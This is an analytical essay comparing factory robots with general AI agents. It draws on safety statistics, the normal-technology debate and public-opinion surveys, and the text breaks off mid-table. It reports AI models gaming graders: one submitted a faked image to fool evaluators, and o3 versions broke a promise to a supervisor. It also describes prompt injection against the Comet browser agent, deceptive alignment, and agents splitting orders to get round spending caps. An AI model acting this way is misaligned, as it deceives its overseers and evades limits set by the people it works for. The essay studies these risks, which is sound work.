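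Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He still held this view in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), where he judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". Twenty years without a disaster is some evidence for that. But Samuel also observed that computers had mainly been used to store and process information, and that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realised, so those years had hardly tested the case that worried Wiener.

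The 1981 comment also describes a reassuring argument that Wiener himself had made. In 1952 he saw no great harm in automatic machinery, partly because he believed that computers would always be far simpler than brains. Samuel pointed out that Wiener had not foreseen how much faster and more complex computers would become. By 1981, chips with a million circuit elements per square centimetre were in prospect. People had continued to rely on the simplicity of computers as it was disappearing.

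### From bottles to paperclips

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more drastic version of the bottle factory example. He imagines an AI that manages production in a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Asking for a limited number might not help, because an AI told to make exactly one million could never be completely certain that it had done so, and might use more and more resources to check its count.

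Both factories maximise output of something trivial, but they have different means of doing so. Wiener's factory can only make bottles, so the damage ends when the owner's money runs out. Bostrom's AI can carry out any plan it is clever enough to devise, including plans to get more money, build more factories and stop people from interfering. Bostrom's story therefore requires a general agent of enormous ability, but not a factory. His earlier version, published in 2003, simply gives a superintelligence the goal of making paperclips.

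The factory is useful in the paperclip story because a goal as dull as making paperclips rules out malice as the explanation. But it may also lead readers to imagine the wrong machine. Someone who pictures the equipment that bends the wire will find the story absurd, because equipment with one product and a fixed set of movements can't buy a steelworks. Someone else may accept the story and start to worry about wire-bending machines. Both have mistaken the AI that manages the factory for a machine on its floor. This is a guess about readers, but an experimenter could test it by giving half of them the factory story and half the same story set in an accounts department.

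### Testing before installation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a literal-minded paperclip maximiser would never reach a position of power, because a system has to behave well in small matters before anyone trusts it with large ones. They imagine a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

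The simpler form of this argument is that engineers test a machine before they install it. For the box-stacking arm, testing is nearly enough. An engineer can run the program with the heaviest box, at top speed, on an almost full pallet, and the arm will behave the same way once installed. The argument holds only if the tests cover the conditions of use and the system behaves in use as it did in the tests.

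Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of software that lacked these features. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. The tool did a single task, so narrowness alone does not make testing sufficient. The makers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and it behaved erratically in long ones.

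Agents raise a further difficulty, which Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls consistency. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company can use it for those tasks and no others. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing each time it tries any task. In the second case it would still pass three trials of the same task in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), so a tester could easily approve it. Narayanan's team measured models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability, which includes consistency, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that for now an agent can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, automated, or used where the stakes are high. A welding robot is automated and used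 where the stakes are high, but it does not need to be general-purpose. Narayanan is a leading defender of learning from past technology, yet this conclusion explains why a welding robot's record does not transfer to agents.

Testing in stages is a better safeguard than testing once, but it works only if a system that would misbehave when the stakes are high also misbehaves when they are low. A system that takes instructions too literally would do so, but one that understands its testers might not. Bostrom's AI can know what the factory's owner meant and still pursue the goal it has. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, usually called deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims during tests and acts on others once it has enough power. They regard it as an important engineering problem, and argue that developers can inspect a system's internals and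 that better AI also means better tools for detecting deception. They may be right, but the engineers who tested robot arms never had to solve this problem, so their success doesn't show how hard it is.

Staged testing also assumes that an institution decides when to adopt a system. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train staff before it can use a sepsis tool, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor had studied some of the most careful users, but the group expects the boldest ones to set the pace of adoption.

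### Keeping the harm inside the cell

A fence protects people from the arm because everything the arm can damage is within its reach. Narayanan and Kapoor extend this idea from machines to countries. They expect AI accidents to do their damage mainly where people use the AI, which gives each government a reason to regulate it well. Their comparison is with nuclear power, where fear of local accidents produced a backlash in many countries instead of a race. (Fallout from Chernobyl did cross borders.)

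A machine that does only a narrow task can still have widespread effects. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Automated high-speed trading probably played a part, though the programs did little except buy and sell. They could not be isolated because they could act only through a market that everybody else was using too. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far, so that nobody has to notice the problem in time.

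A company can also contain a general system. If the office agent could only read invoices and write a report for the manager, most of its mistakes would reach only the manager. Computer security specialists call this least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it for AI, along with making actions reversible wherever possible. But this restriction would stop the agent from negotiating with suppliers. Much of the agent's value comes from what it does outside the office, whereas the arm does its whole job inside its fence.

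An agent may also try to get around a permission, whereas a robot arm does not try to get past its fence. If the agent cannot place an order above its spending cap, it may split the order in two or ask a colleague to place it. The same persistence makes it useful when a supplier drops out. Agents also differ from arms when many copies share a fault. A thousand agents built on one faulty model may all write to the same suppliers in the same week, whereas a thousand arms with the same software fault will each damage only their own cell. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, but they consider the concentration of power the bigger problem and want to prevent it by keeping control of such systems dispersed.

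### Cash machines and bank tellers

People who expect AI to leave employment intact, including politicians, often cite the cash machine. According to Narayanan (2026), cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew because each branch still needed them for work the machines could not do.

The number of tellers is the number of branches multiplied by the tellers in each. If cash machines cut the staff of a branch from 20 to 12, total employment rises only if the number of branches grows by more than two thirds. The argument therefore depends on demand growing enough to outweigh the labour saved, and on people keeping the remaining tasks. Neither condition is guaranteed to last, and US banks have employed fewer tellers since customers took up banking by phone and computer.

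Narayanan applies similar reasoning to software engineers. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of their work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, a project still needs 2/3 + 1/30 = 70% of the original labour. Demand for software would have to grow by 43% to keep everyone employed. That is far easier to imagine than the tenfold growth needed if AI made the whole job ten times faster. Radiologists and translators are further examples. Radiology employment has grown since the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted its collapse, and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable although machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago.

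All these calculations assume that the machine's share of the job stays fixed. Cash machines never became able to sell mortgages, so tellers could move into selling them. A general agent might take over the deciding and the delivering as well, and then some of the new tasks that appear when the old ones get cheaper. As agents become more general, the history of cash machines becomes less useful for predicting their effect on jobs. Narayanan answers that unreliability, regulation and the need for accountable people will keep humans in charge of the work for a long time, much as a crane operator is in charge of the lifting. The history of tellers is only weak evidence for this forecast about agents.

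The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor named copywriters and translators among the few occupations that had already seen substantial job losses, but a year later Narayanan reported that the number of translators was stable. Layoffs are also hard to interpret because, according to Narayanan, every company he and Kapoor examined that had blamed AI for its layoffs was under financial pressure.

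### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the strongest case for using the past as a guide, and they do so without confusing agents with industrial robots. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, two earlier general-purpose technologies that transformed society. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar course, because new methods must become products, people must adopt those products, and organisations must reorganise around them.

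Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does harm when people use it, so every step between the laboratory and its use is a chance to set limits. They care less about how capable a system is than about how much power it has to change the world, and people decide how much power to give it. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they want to make sure the systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in limiting that power through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and restricted access.

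There is historical evidence that societies can make companies bear the costs of neglecting safety. Steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants all went through periods when companies competed by neglecting it, until regulation changed their incentives. Among driverless car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. The essay's counterexample is social media, where companies arguably neglected safety for years without much penalty because it is hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. Harm is similarly hard to trace when an AI agent slowly worsens the terms a factory gets from its suppliers, but easier when an agent crashes a vehicle.

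In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer some misreadings. They deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They claim that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They take from history a set of causes, such as slow adoption and regulation after accidents, which they expect to operate again. They do not use past technologies to calculate the odds of disaster. They hold that AI risk has no useful reference class for this, and they distrust all numerical estimates of it.

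Critics have disputed this step from history to AI. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that the systems Narayanan and Kapoor foresee would come close to artificial general intelligence, which would not be normal. This objection is mostly to the title, and they partly agree with it, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been better in an ideal world.

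The objection most relevant to agents comes from the AI Futures Project. It agrees that external controls are valuable while AI is near human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or more agent-like, but it expects AI to become both. It argues that ordinary computer security assumes an attacker with limited skill and resources, and that a good password is little use against a national intelligence service. Intelligence services themselves do not rely on passwords alone, and work hard to find out whether their staff are loyal. The group also thinks that the companies developing AI will adopt it fastest, since they face little regulation and know how to use it, so slow adoption in hospitals would not hold back the development of more capable systems.

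The group also objects to the essay's description of catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, one whose true probability may be zero. It compares this with early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and others relied on the base rate, since most outbreaks come to little. The base rate was misleading because the conditions that had contained earlier outbreaks were absent. One example chosen with hindsight cannot show that extrapolation is usually better, but it illustrates the same error as the reassuring arguments about switches and fences.

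Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the *Guide* that the criticism mostly did not address what they had argued. They still thought control without alignment was achievable and not particularly hard, and they expected their framework to hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan qualified the thesis in his July 2026 keynote, saying the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He doubted that any single laboratory milestone would produce such a discontinuity. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

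Both camps therefore accept that external limits can keep an agent safe up to some level of ability. They disagree about whether people will keep imposing those limits, and whether the limits will hold against agents that are better than their overseers at finding ways around them. Past technologies are good evidence about how companies and regulators behave, but very little evidence about whether the limits will hold, because technologies such as electricity do not search for ways around safety measures.

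### Operators who lose the skill to take over

One worrying lesson from industrial automation applies readily to general agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what is left for people to do in a highly automated plant. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the equipment and take over when it fails.

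Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring a system and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a control system may be a beginner again by the time it fails. Taking over is also likely to require more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong with the plant. Monitoring is difficult because even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The automation can also hide the fault. If the heating element in a moulding press is wearing out, the controller will keep raising the power to compensate, and the temperature will not start to fall until the power reaches 100%.

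These problems arise wherever a person is responsible for work that a machine normally does, as the office agent's manager is. In the first month, the manager reads every contract closely and can spot a bad one after years of negotiating with the same suppliers. Two years and several hundred sound contracts later, the manager signs without reading. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who must approve every action tends to become a rubber stamp, and they prefer monitoring that calls for human attention only when something looks wrong. But Bainbridge thought people were bad at monitoring for rare failures, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such monitoring to make up a growing share of human work.

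Narayanan describes a personal version of the problem as a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and lose what little skill they had. His remedy is to master a task before handing any of it to AI. Bainbridge saw that this would get harder with time, because the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and their successors would never have that experience. Simulators can help operators prepare for known faults but not for faults that nobody has thought of, and an agent that composes its own actions can produce more of those than a moulding press can.

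Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. A company that bought an AI agent to save money on purchasing staff is unlikely to keep paying those staff to practise purchasing.

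## What the records of factory robots and AI agents show

Many deaths involving factory robots happen at the moment that concerned Bainbridge, when automation fails and a person has to step in. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "autonomous" and "driverless", then read the descriptions to confirm that a robot had played a part. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, at least 24 of which happened during maintenance of the robot. Seventeen descriptions specified the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of these the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

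Thirty-five of the 41 victims were men, and the largest age group was 35 to 44. Most worked for employers with more than 100 staff. Thirty-two worked in manufacturing, including 12 who made cars or other transport equipment. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary. In 32 cases the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power.

Investigations of three deaths describe machines making ordinary movements while somebody was in the way. In one, an injection moulding machine began its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for maintenance tools. In another, a laser-guided forklift started up again as a worker was removing debris from it. In the third, in 1984, a die-casting operator walked into a robot's cell without shutting off the power, and the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection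 System*, he had 15 years' experience of die casting and had finished a week of robotics training three weeks earlier.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

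To calculate risk from such counts, researchers need to know the exposure, such as how many hours people spend within reach of a robot. Layne had no such figure. US deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. If US factories followed the world trend, the risk per robot probably fell, but nobody can tell from these numbers by how much. The South Korean figures have the same limitation. Manufacturing had 96% of the accidents but also 89% of the robots.

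Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Layne found 41 but believes that may be too low. Researchers at Layne's own institute had earlier reported 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, a period two years shorter than Layne's, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that injury records lack a standard code for robots, so the count depends on which words a researcher searches for and which words somebody wrote on the form.

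### Fences, stop buttons and padlocks

A fence protects people who have no reason to be near the robot. But a worker must go inside to clear a jam, and a colleague who doesn't know someone is there may close the gate and restart the line. An emergency stop doesn't help if nobody is watching. In 1979, in the first US death caused by a robot, the arm kept working after it struck a worker in a car plant, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes.

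Lockout protects workers during maintenance. Before entering the robot's cell, the worker cuts the power, padlocks the switch in the off position and keeps the key, so nobody can restart the robot until the worker has come out and removed the lock. Layne considers guarded cells, together with complete shutdown and lockout during non-routine work, the most effective protection against traditional industrial robots.

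ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers both the robot and the cell around it. It requires an emergency stop. When someone must work inside the cell with the power on, for example to teach the arm a new path, the standard limits the arm to 250 mm per second and requires a hand-held switch that stops it when the worker lets go. The 2025 revision specifies in more detail how reliable these safety functions must be and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also incorporates the formerly separate rules for robots that work beside people without a fence, which limit how fast such a robot may approach a person and how hard it may press against them.

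Tests by the German Aerospace Center show why those limits matter. Researchers drove a lightweight robot arm holding sharp tools, such as knives and screwdrivers, into lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*.

All these measures control motion or power, so they work whatever the robot is making.

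### What deployed agents may do

The most useful public record of AI agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), catalogues products rather than accidents. It documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to accept a high-level goal, make at least three tool calls without help, be able to change things on a computer, and handle general tasks instead of a single speciality.

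The index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, operate at levels 4 and 5, and two of the five browser agents give users no easy way to intervene before a task is finished. Business agents change level after installation. People configure them step by step, but once the agents are running, they may respond to a new email or a changed database entry with nobody involved.

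Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that run on their own have none, and on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole installation. By contrast, the box-stacking arm must have its red emergency stop button to meet ISO 10218. However, Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the products, so an agent may have a stop control that its developer has not described.

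Developers disclose little about safety. The index has eight safety questions for each of 30 agents, and the researchers could find no public information for 135 of the 240 answers. They found no results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no sign of outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. This distinction matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has access to a company's payments.

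Disclosure also varies widely. Public information was available on all eight questions for Anthropic's Claude Code, but on only one for each of the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. Eight of the 30 agents, including Claude Code, had known incidents or reported security concerns. A product with no known incidents may be safer, or fewer people may have examined it.

The best-documented cases concern Comet, a browser agent from the company Perplexity. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet would carry out commands written in the text of a malicious webpage. Others found that a specially written link could make it extract data from services the user had connected to it. This weakness, called prompt injection, arises because a language model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text and may fail to keep them apart. A crushed box can jam the box-stacking arm but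 cannot give it a different task. Researchers demonstrated these attacks on Comet, and the index does not report that anyone lost data through them.

Amazon also threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. This kind of dispute comes from how a company designs its product, and would arise even if the agent did exactly what its user asked.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

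The agents in the index are designed to be general, but that does not show how many kinds of work they can do well. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken professionals 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

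An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as automated if the agent's version is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5's successor.

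Some of the improvement came from the setup around the model. In July a second agent inspected each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while its competitors had $50. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

No welding robot could do any of these projects. The score is an average, though, so an agent could reach 41.3% by doing very well in some categories and badly in others. The index also leaves out physical work and projects that require talking to people. A factory would soon remove a robot arm that left more than half its boxes unstacked. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

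In the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of the finished object in a 3D modelling project. Evaluators could discover this only by opening the 3D file and examining the geometry. When the organisers tried using AI evaluators instead of people, the AI evaluators overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. If automated evaluators are this easy to fool, a model trained on their scores may learn to produce work that only looks right.

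### Learning to please the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever the grader seems likely to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

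Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same task. The documents described only what each authority preferred, never how an AI had behaved, so that the models would have no example to imitate. The measure is

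gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f),

where f is some behaviour and R is how often the model shows it. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a programming task. The table gives the share of test runs in which it broke the promise.

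| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the early version, believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. For the late version it multiplied them by 68. (The odds are the share of broken promises divided by the share kept, so 0.87 / 0.13 = 6.7 against 0.09 / 0.91 = 0.099.)

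The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any fictional documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty almost eliminated the lying, and a tester who saw only that condition would have thought the model fairly trustworthy.

The pattern recurred in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying regulatory reports. It also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU laws changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known authority. The measure usually identified that authority, but on three of four sets of tasks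 it wrongly showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

In the promise test, the tool worked, and the model used it competently for a purpose its supervisor had ruled out. Nothing malfunctioned the way a sensor or a motor does. As with the office agent's spending cap, an external limit would still have helped, because a supervisor who disabled the tool would not have needed the promise.

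The evidence comes from one training run, short tasks and beliefs the researchers had implanted. The versions they tested were not finished products. The experiment shows that training can produce this tendency, but not how often deployed agents act on it or whom they harm. Comparing its 87% with Layne's 41 deaths is therefore wrong. The experiment is more comparable to the test with knives and lamb tissue, which also showed what could happen under conditions researchers had arranged.

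### Agents inside factories

The two kinds of system now overlap. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, survey language-model agents for every stage of industry from product design to maintenance. Some are only software, and others control robots, vehicles or machine tools. The survey arranges them in five levels of capability:

1. Tool assistance: the agent finds documents or does calculations on request, and a person chooses the procedure and makes the decisions.
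2. Task execution: it completes a well-defined job alone, such as a routine fault diagnosis, but needs a person when something unexpected happens.
3. Scenario expertise: it breaks down and solves problems across a whole industrial scenario, under more complex constraints.
4. Cross-process autonomy: it works across several processes.
5. Self-evolution: it continues to improve itself.

Most current systems seem to belong near the bottom. Ren and colleagues describe industrial applications as early-stage and often dependent on predefined workflows. Zhang reports that existing systems mainly assist users, monitor equipment and optimise processes. Siemens, for instance, has supplied companies such as Thyssenkrupp with AI assistants for design work. More ambitious systems may follow soon, since China's plan for AI in manufacturing sets a target of 1,000 industrial agents by 2027.

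Manufacturers have good reason to be cautious, because a language model's output varies partly by chance, and Ren and colleagues warn that an unchecked error can damage equipment or halt production. Engineers have established methods for verifying a conventional controller, but Zhang considers verifying agent-run factories an open research problem. One proposal is to let the agent plan and have certified conventional equipment carry out the plan. For example, the agent could request a mould temperature of 65 °C, and a controller with fixed limits would accept or refuse the request. Engineers have not settled which decisions to leave to the agent.

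The label "industrial" is still a guide to a system's physical hazards. If an agent restarts a palletising line while somebody is clearing a jam, the arm is as dangerous as if a colleague had pressed the button. A padlock on the power switch works equally well in both cases, provided that the agent cannot restore the power by another route. A factory manager is therefore right to infer from past automation that lockout protects workers from a moving arm, even if an agent runs the line.

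But the word no longer shows whether a system follows fixed steps or how many kinds of task it can do. A level 1 assistant that looks up manuals and a level 3 agent that reschedules production may run in the same plant under the same label. Lockout doesn't protect workers from the agent's bad decisions. Suppose the agent postpones a sensor's cleaning for six weeks to meet an output target, the sensor fails, and a worker dies while clearing the resulting jam. An investigator would probably record that running machinery had caught the worker during maintenance. Layne's search for the word "robot" would find the robot arm, but the statistics would include the agent's decision only if someone had recorded it.

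## What surveys show about the public

The most familiar evidence that the public confuses factory machines with AI comes from people's use of the word "robot". *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI, "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence to a friend?" Of the 622 people who answered, 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, which the paper counted as a plausible definition. According to the paper's summary, 25% thought AI meant robots.

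That 25% represents 156 answers that mentioned robots, or about 14% of everyone surveyed. It would include an answer saying that AI helps robots to see. Cave and colleagues consider such answers less accurate because robots often have little intelligence and AI does not need a body. They also find the mix-up understandable, since the two fields overlap and films usually give AI a body. The works of fiction that people named were all films or television series, such as *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*.

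The researchers worried that people who picture AI as a robot might think about killer robots instead of biased algorithms, and so fear the wrong thing. Picturing a factory robot that stays behind its fence would be more comforting, but the 25% figure does not show that anyone had a factory robot in mind.

### What people associate with AI

Cave and colleagues then gave people a definition of AI and asked about eight predictions. The two best known were about automation. The table compares them with the prediction that computers will become more powerful than people. Respondents rated their feelings and expectations on ten-point scales, and the percentages count only answers in the three points at each end.

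| Prediction | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers will do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| We will rely too much on machines, which will replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Computers will become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

People felt very differently about the two automation stories, so thinking of AI as automation does not by itself make people relaxed about it. They were nearly as worried about powerful computers as about being replaced. However, the replacement prediction is hard to interpret because it combines jobs with friendships, and the researchers acknowledge that they worded it badly.

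This survey predates ChatGPT. The closest recent equivalent is *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), which asked US adults for the best metaphor for how AI works. It collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The largest were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). The robot group included both "a robot that tries to think" and the Terminator. The tool group, which included calculators, car engines and Swiss Army knives, is probably closer to how people think of industrial automation.

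British respondents could mention robots along with anything else, while each American had to choose one comparison, so the drop from 25% to 8% does not show that fewer people connect AI with robots. In the American data, robot metaphors became more common over time, as did comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants. Comparisons to computers and search engines became less common.

Cheng and colleagues measured anthropomorphism by having a language model estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in each metaphor:

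A = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

The study counts "AI is a teacher" as a humanlike metaphor because "he" or "she" fits a teacher better than "it" does. The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% over the study. If Americans' main mistake were to treat AI as a simple tool, this trend would be moving them away from that mistake, though possibly towards the opposite one of treating AI as too human.

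The metaphors people chose were also correlated with their attitudes. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Adding the metaphors and their tone raised this to 21%. But "god", "brain" and "thief" best predicted trust and willingness to use AI, with "thief" predicting less of both. Comparisons to tools and robots were weaker predictors. Trust also differs from perceived danger, since a person may trust a chatbot's answers and still fear what its successors will do.

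### Today's AI and high-level machine intelligence

Asking the same people about two kinds of AI is a more direct way to look for confusion. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in a survey of 2,000 US adults published in January 2019. They asked how much respondents supported developing AI and developing high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Average support was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale for high-level machine intelligence, and the two answers correlated at 0.61.

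The 0.24-point gap shows that people did not treat the two as exactly the same, but it is small. If the standard deviation were 1.2, a plausible value for such a scale, Cohen's d would be 0.2. The average also doesn't show how many people made the distinction. About a quarter of respondents could have lowered their answer by one point while everyone else gave the same answer twice, or many could have changed their answers in opposite directions, with the changes largely cancelling out.

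The correlation measures whether people who support one technology more than others do also tend to support the other more. Squaring it gives 0.37, so support for AI accounts for about 37% of the variation in support for high-level machine intelligence. This could happen if people carried their opinion of today's AI over to more powerful machines, but also if some people trust scientists and support most new technologies. Even people who clearly distinguish the two technologies could produce a perfect correlation. If four people rated AI at 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the more powerful machines at 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation would be 1, even though each person rated AI one point higher.

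Other answers suggest that people did not simply base one opinion on the other. Zhang and Dafoe report in *General attitudes toward AI* (Center for the Governance of AI) that respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less severe of 15 global risks over the next ten years. Yet 12% expected high-level machine intelligence to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21% expected it to be bad on balance. The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence arriving within ten years at about 54%. People may have expected the harm to come later, or they may have answered each question without thinking about the other.

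Neither question concerned industrial automation, so the survey tests only whether people separate weaker from stronger AI. The definition respondents read also blurred the distinction between automation and agents. It described AI as able to act "without explicit human instructions", then gave examples of existing uses. These could include image classification and translation, even though a translation program needs a person to give it a text and choose the language.

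Some pollsters have asked about robots and AI in a single question. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported that 60% of the British public expected "robots or programmes equipped with artificial intelligence" to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked in 2017 whether "robots and artificial intelligence" require careful management, and 88% agreed. Respondents who worried only about AI could not say so in either survey question. Zhang and Dafoe gave Americans separate versions of the Eurobarometer statement for AI and robots, and agreement hardly differed between them, but careful management is easy to support for almost any machine.

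### How the public and experts rate 71 scenarios

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany, about specific things that AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 scenarios, chosen at random from a list of 71, on how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026, but the survey dates from early 2023.

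The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Both groups viewed the average scenario negatively overall (−4 for the experts and −20 for the public).

The gap in perceived risk varied greatly from one scenario to another:

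| In ten years, AI… | Risk according to experts | Risk according to the public |
|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | −34.5 | 2.3 |
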